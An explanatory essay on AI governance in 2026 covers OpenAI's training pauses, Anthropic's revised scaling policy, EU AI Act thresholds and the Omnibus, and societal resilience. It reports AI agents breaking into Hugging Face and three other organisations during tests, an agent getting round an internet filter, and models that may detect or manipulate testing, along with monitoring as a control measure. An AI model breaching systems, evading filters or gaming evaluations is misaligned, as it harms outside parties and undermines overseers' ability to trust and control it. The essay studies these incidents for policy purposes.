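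The threshold was useful here, since OpenAI had stricter security requirements in force more than three weeks before it was sure they were necessary. But the company also decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough. In the version of the framework that Karnofsky described in 2024, OpenAI could not further develop a model that still scored "critical" after safeguards. The outcome of such a rule depends heavily on how effective the company judges its own safeguards to be.

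Several of the summer's pauses had a different cause. In July, during a cyber test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, while the September account ties the two-week pause more closely to the incident. The table separates the measures. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

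| What OpenAI paused | Main trigger |
|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, immediately after the break-in | Incident |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Incident, with the evidence about Astra as a further reason |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements, from 7 August | Capability threshold |
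| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | Both |

Another pause followed in September, when OpenAI said it would halt other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got round an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. In both accounts, an incident triggered the pause. Anthropic also reported at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests.

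Incidents therefore did more than thresholds to stop training in these months. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so a promise tied to that level could not have prevented the attack. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while an incident can also show what it tends to do and where its containment is weak. Developers could include both kinds of trigger in their commitments.

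### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they did not. Version 3.0 of the framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends to the whole industry.

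The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards match theirs. The policy does not require a pause in a close race with careless rivals, the situation that many people fear most. A later revision states that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

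Anthropic (2026) explains the change partly by arguing that if one developer stops while the rest continue, the least careful companies set the pace. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the thresholds proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

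In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that they first viewed the change rather negatively but came to see it more positively. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Anthropic has kept its existing safeguards, and it now publishes regular risk reports that also cover some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund would rather Anthropic be honest about its limits than make a promise it would not keep.

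They also point out that the change removes a credible signal of danger. A pause would have been credible because it would have hurt the company that announced it. They doubt that a report calling the risk unacceptable would cause the same alarm if Anthropic released the model anyway.

### Four weaknesses and the replies to them

Tests can miss a model's abilities. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as prompting it to reason in steps. It also had no reliable way to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Defenders reply that testers can try harder to draw out abilities, and that a buffer and the "cannot rule out" standard make up for some of what tests miss. This is a good answer for a developer deciding about its own model, but Anthropic found it less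 useful for persuading others, because a company that admits it is only being cautious gives its competitors little reason to follow.

A larger buffer doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. OpenAI tried to provoke bad behaviour with decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving its task. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. That is encouraging, but Astra would also have avoided the decoys if it had recognised them.

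Defenders respond by adding protections that do not depend on the model's honesty. Shah and colleagues propose treating the model like an untrusted employee, with limited access and constant monitoring. At OpenAI, staff who receive the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Such protections can work even if every earlier test was misleading, as long as the monitors, which are often AI systems themselves, catch the harmful action.

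Developers can also move a threshold as their models approach it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would have obliged it to produce a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. Two weeks later, its new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, compressing two years of progress into one. Williams and Freund report that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, because that could require very costly safeguards or a pause. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people writing commitments in 2020 would have called for a pause once AI seemed deceptive, and that models have since seemed deceptive or come close to it.

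Defenders reply that early thresholds were bound to be wrong. Karnofsky called the work "experimenting and prototyping" and expected some of it to look ill-conceived within a year or two. In 2024, Anthropic decided that it had set an early threshold, for models that copy themselves and survive on their own, at a level that did not justify stricter safeguards. Before it dropped the research threshold, it also began to publish reports on the risk of sabotage, so that it would not rely only on its own judgement that its models fell below that threshold. But when a company can change a threshold alone, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or found the promise inconvenient. They could tell more easily if an independent body had to approve the change.

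Finally, nobody can enforce a voluntary promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, said he would have felt betrayed by Anthropic's new policy if he had ever believed in the old one, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another LessWrong post. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitments never had to be ironclad, because a company would hurry to build the safeguards to avoid the embarrassment of falling short.

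Embarrassment seems to make companies keep moderately demanding promises but not the most demanding ones. Anthropic developed better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons to meet its own standard, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such frameworks. But Anthropic could afford those filters, while keeping the pledge it dropped might have put it behind its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive defended the change by asking what sense unilateral commitments made "if competitors are blazing ahead".

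Karnofsky warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low, and that regulation would have to follow. California, New York and the European Union now expect large developers to publish frameworks, but the developers still write most of the content. Writing for OpenAI in September, Lehane (2026) went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on capabilities. Anthropic suggests in its policy that third parties should decide which developers have to make a safety argument and whether the argument is adequate. The company that wanted to release the model in the pathogen case would then no longer decide whether its own tests had ruled out the danger.

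## Revisable rules and societal resilience

A legislature that takes these decisions away from companies can also set a threshold in the wrong place, so lawmakers sometimes include in the law a way to correct its rules. The last column of the table matters a lot in practice because legislators are busy and the evidence is often late.

| Device | How it works | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The law contains a date on which it expires | The rule lapses |
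| Mandatory review | An authority must report by a set date on how the rule is working | The rule continues |
| Sandbox or experimental law | A few firms, or one region, come under different rules for a limited time | The ordinary rules apply again |
| Delegated power | The legislature lets another body change specified details | The details stay as they are |

Under a sunset clause, a rule's supporters have to win a second vote to keep it. This is useful for a costly ban adopted on thin evidence, since officials cannot keep the ban going out of habit. A sunset clause suits a reporting duty badly, because a company that knew of a danger could gain by keeping quiet until the duty expired, and the government would lose the reports it needed.

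The US Congress has made some temporary measures permanent and let others lapse. In 2001 it passed the Patriot Act with an expiry date for several surveillance powers, and in 2006 it made most of them permanent. It also banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994 and let the ban lapse in 2004. Legislators may have weighed the evidence each time, or they may have followed whichever side was better organised. Two cases are also too few to show how often legislators revise temporary laws.

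In a regulatory sandbox, a company and a regulator agree on a plan for testing a product under supervision. The regulator gives advice and can stop the test if a serious danger appears. The company does not risk a fine as long as it follows the plan. Spain has already opened a sandbox for AI, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*. A regulator can use a sandbox to find out whether a rule is workable, but it learns less about harm, because companies with something to hide will probably not volunteer.

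An experimental law can cover more people. For example, a country might require outside audits of hiring software in two regions for three years and compare complaints there with complaints elsewhere. This would be much harder with a chatbot that people in every region use over the internet.

### The EU's computing threshold

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* presents the European Union's AI Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, because the Act applies early and includes ways to adapt it. The Act's training-compute threshold, one of its most important numbers, is a good test of this claim. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, officials presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers).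 The developer then has extra duties to deal with risks of large-scale harm.

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, or fragment of text, that it learns from:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the threshold. Such a rule is appealing because a developer can do this calculation before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do.

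Inference-time scaling, the use of more computing power when a model answers, weakens the link between the computing power used to train a model and its abilities. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from it in mathematics, software engineering and science. Suppose two models each took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and one uses a hundred times more computing power on each answer. That model may be far better at finding flaws in software, but both are below the threshold.

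The threshold can also catch too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Raising it would exempt the ordinary models, but it would also exempt more models that owe their ability to inference-time scaling, so no single training-compute threshold can correct both errors.

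The Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend the threshold or add other benchmarks and indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art, according to the text at ai-act-law.eu. The Commission can also designate an individual model that falls below the threshold.

The Commission makes such amendments by delegated act, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets out the current procedure. An act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months and can revoke the Commission's power at any time. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them opposes this, whereas a sunset clause would end it by default.

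So far this power has changed little. In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one, and in September the figure in the Act was still 10²⁵. There is a good reason to hesitate, since a developer that spends a year planning a model wants to know which rules will apply to it. But the delay is at least evidence that a rule can go unchanged even when it is easy to revise on paper.

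### The 2026 Omnibus

Over the same period, the EU revised much more of the Act through ordinary legislation, which is slower. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and it came into force on 27 July 2026. It set later deadlines for high-risk systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit and policing or in products such as medical devices. The table lists some of the main changes.

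| Provision | Original Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| A working sandbox in each member state | By 2 August 2026 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks on content from generators already on the market | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
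| AI literacy of staff | Employers must ensure it | Employers must take measures to support it |
| AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or of children | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

The official explanation is that the EU corrected a mistake. Standards bodies were late in writing technical standards, and member states were late in setting up authorities. Companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what the law required, and the recitals, which give the law's reasons, state that the burden had proved "heavier than expected". The new dates also make the sandboxes more useful. Originally, a country could open its sandbox on the day the duties for high-risk uses began. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that companies will now have at least four months to learn from a sandbox before those duties begin.

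The Omnibus also tightened some rules. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, Parliament and the Council gave companies less time to mark AI-generated content than the Commission had proposed. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models began as planned on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Critics see the deal as a concession to pressure. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* describes it as the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation. It also links lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, to the removal of most AI in machinery from the Act's direct requirements. Before the deal, European data protection authorities warned of backsliding and civil society groups argued that a delay would weaken fundamental rights, according to Foxxelabs' *EU AI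 Act's August 2026 Compliance Split*, a commentary on a small company's website.

Both accounts can be partly true, because pressure is most effective when a good argument supports it. The official reasons for the delay concern how ready standards bodies and authorities were, and include no finding that recruitment software or credit scoring is safer than legislators thought in 2024. The delay was therefore a response to evidence about the rule and its administration, while the danger that the rule addresses stayed roughly the same.

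The new bans are a clearer case of learning about harm. The recitals justify them by the widespread use of "nudification" apps, which had made the harm obvious. In January 2026 the Commission had also opened an investigation into the social media company X after manipulated sexual images from its AI tool Grok appeared on the platform. The victims in this case were identifiable, whereas someone rejected for a job by a biased program may never find out, so there is less public pressure to keep the recruitment rules on schedule.

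For some systems the delay will last much longer than sixteen months. A high-risk system that is on the market before the new date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and further units of the same type and model are also exempt. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) A company that starts selling recruitment software in November 2027 may never have to comply if it doesn't significantly change the design. The exemption existed before, but the Omnibus extends it to products from sixteen more months, and the exemption gives companies a reason not to improve those products.

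Revision also created problems for the companies it was meant to help. The final text appeared on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline, and Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes that many organisations will have to reconsider their compliance plans. A firm that had prepared on time gained nothing over one that had counted on a delay, and may also wait next time. Perhaps for this reason, legislators set fixed dates instead of tying them to the publication of standards. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

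### Whether easy revision means easy weakening

Any procedure that allows a rule to be tightened quickly also allows it to be loosened quickly, and the people who want it looser are often better organised. But making a rule hard to change is weak protection against loosening it. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems through its full legislative process, while the compute threshold that the Commission can change by itself did not change. Political demand seems to have mattered more than how hard each rule was to change.

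Legislators can limit what a revision may do. The Omnibus lets the Commission waive some requirements of the Act that overlap with other product laws, but only if overall protection does not fall. Parliament and the Council can also block a delegated act or revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts, although revocation does not undo those already in force. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*. The panel can make it embarrassing to ignore the evidence, but it cannot veto a political decision.

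All these protections slow down good corrections along with bad ones. A government could avoid some of this delay by stating in advance what evidence would justify a change in either direction. In the pathogen case, it could promise to lift a filter on biological questions if two independent uplift studies found that AI gave novices no real help, and to restrict access further if they found that it helped a lot. This would be an if-then commitment for the rule itself. Officials could still break the promise, but they would have to do so in public and explain why the evidence no longer mattered.

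### Keeping a model alterable after release

Revising a rule achieves little if nobody can change the technology any more. If a developer keeps the model on its own computers (hosted access), it can correct a fault for every user at once, but it can't do this once people have downloaded the weights.

Developers can also release a model in stages, to progressively larger groups. Suppose a fault harms one user in 5,000. In a first group of 1,000 users, there is only about an 18 per cent chance that it harms anyone. In a second group of 50,000, it will almost certainly appear, harming about ten people, and the developer can still correct it before millions have access. Staged release is a sensible way to find faults such as bad medical advice, but it is much less suitable for a fault that could cause a catastrophe the first time it occurs, or for deliberate misuse, which carefully chosen early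 users are unlikely to attempt.

A company that hosts its model can change or restrict it after release, but only while the weights stay private. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights by December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. They also estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. Even if a company keeps its weights private, an open-weight model may therefore offer the same dangerous ability before long.

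Developers who intend to publish a model's weights have to take most precautions before release. They can give auditors full access, or remove dangerous material from the training data. In research that Bengio and colleagues cite, filtering the data was ten times more effective than defences added after training at preventing people from retraining a model for harm, though filtering may also remove useful abilities.

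### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

If dangerous abilities will spread anyway, governments might do better to prepare society for them. Narayanan and Kapoor make this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they doubt that experts will soon agree with people who expect an uncontrollable superintelligence. Their argument has four main steps:

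1. Measures against one of these futures can make the other worse. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but it also concentrates power and leaves many services dependent on the same models.
2. Governments cannot settle the matter by comparing expected costs, because nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities.
3. They should therefore prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong.
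4. Resilience usually passes this test and restriction usually fails it.

They define resilience as acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They sort such measures into four groups and think three are worth having whatever happens: protecting institutions such as the free press, building expertise in government, and direct defences such as early warning systems. The fourth group includes competition and open-weight releases, which would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures too, but cautiously and while preparing to change course.

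The last recommendation is the weakest, because a government that encouraged open-weight releases could stop encouraging them but could not recall models already released. This is the kind of problem Collingridge described. The measures in the first three groups do not depend on anything so hard to reverse.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think "nonproliferation", meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, will fail in practice. The methods for building models are widely known, training keeps getting cheaper, and criminals ignore licences. A country that relied on such limits would be very vulnerable if someone leaked a model's weights.

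The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of their economic argument but thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. They reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which treats an intervention as more extraordinary the more it is based on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. They do not rule out such action but want a stronger justification for it.

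Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is from computer security. For years, free software tools have found flaws at a scale no human could match, and attackers could use them as easily as anyone. Defenders gained more from these tools, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Companies also paid outsiders to report flaws and became better at repairing them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

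### Resisting, absorbing, recovering and adapting

Bengio and colleagues divide resilience into four functions. Society can resist a shock by making it less likely or less severe, absorb it by keeping essential services running, recover from it, and adapt so that the next one does less damage. The table gives some of their examples.

| Function | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Companies that make DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences | Organisations look for weaknesses and repair them |
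| Absorb | Health authorities detect an outbreak early and trace contacts | Operators isolate infected systems and switch to backups |
| Recover | Hospitals use stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics | Technicians restore data from offline copies |
| Adapt | Governments strengthen international biosecurity rules | Firms report incidents so that others can learn from them |

In the pathogen case, screening DNA orders would be useful even if the model gave novices no real help, because screening also works against someone who learned from a textbook. A government could therefore adopt it without waiting for an uplift study.

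The functions also depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail.

There is little evidence on how well such measures would work against harm from AI. Most examples come from older hazards, and Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts as uneven and largely untested. Funding is also small relative to the industry. The UK's AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million for projects to protect societal systems, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. Everyone benefits from resilience, so no single company has much reason to pay for it.

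Narayanan and Kapoor add that resilience requires many public bodies to cooperate, which the US federal government does badly. A president can restrict a company by order, but cannot prepare thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies that way. This is a serious difficulty for their proposal. In his World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan concludes that society has work to do on catastrophic risks but is "on track", which seems optimistic given how little anyone has tested.

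### Harms too large or too fast to recover from

Resilience works best when a society survives the first shock and has time to respond. Suppose a new disease starts with 100 cases, the number doubles every four days, and health authorities need 40 days to detect it and slow it down. There will be about 100,000 cases by then. If better monitoring cuts the delay to 20 days, there will be only 3,200. But if cases double every two days, a 40-day delay leads to about 100 million. If a disease spreads fast enough, no realistic hospital system can absorb the damage, and a society that has lost its doctors or its power supply may not be able to recover. These figures are invented, but Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

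Narayanan and Kapoor reply that resilience also includes stopping attacks. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and governments can intervene at each of these points. They also argue that restriction would not prevent the catastrophe for long. If it delays the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months, a country that neglected its other defences will suffer more when the delay ends.

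They call the escape of AI systems from human control the most speculative of the risks. They expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has behaved well in less important ones, and to shut down one that misbehaves. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 complicates this argument, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. A system may be able to do harm outside the company testing it before anyone trusts it with important decisions.

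Their reply about delay is stronger, but it better supports combining restriction with resilience than choosing between them. If hospitals need six months to repair the flaws that a new model can find, a six-month restriction could prevent most of the damage, while a two-month restriction would leave many hospitals exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, since they think restricting access may help in the short run and that tests before release could give defenders more time. OpenAI's plan to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group at first could also give defenders time, until an open-weight model has the same abilities.
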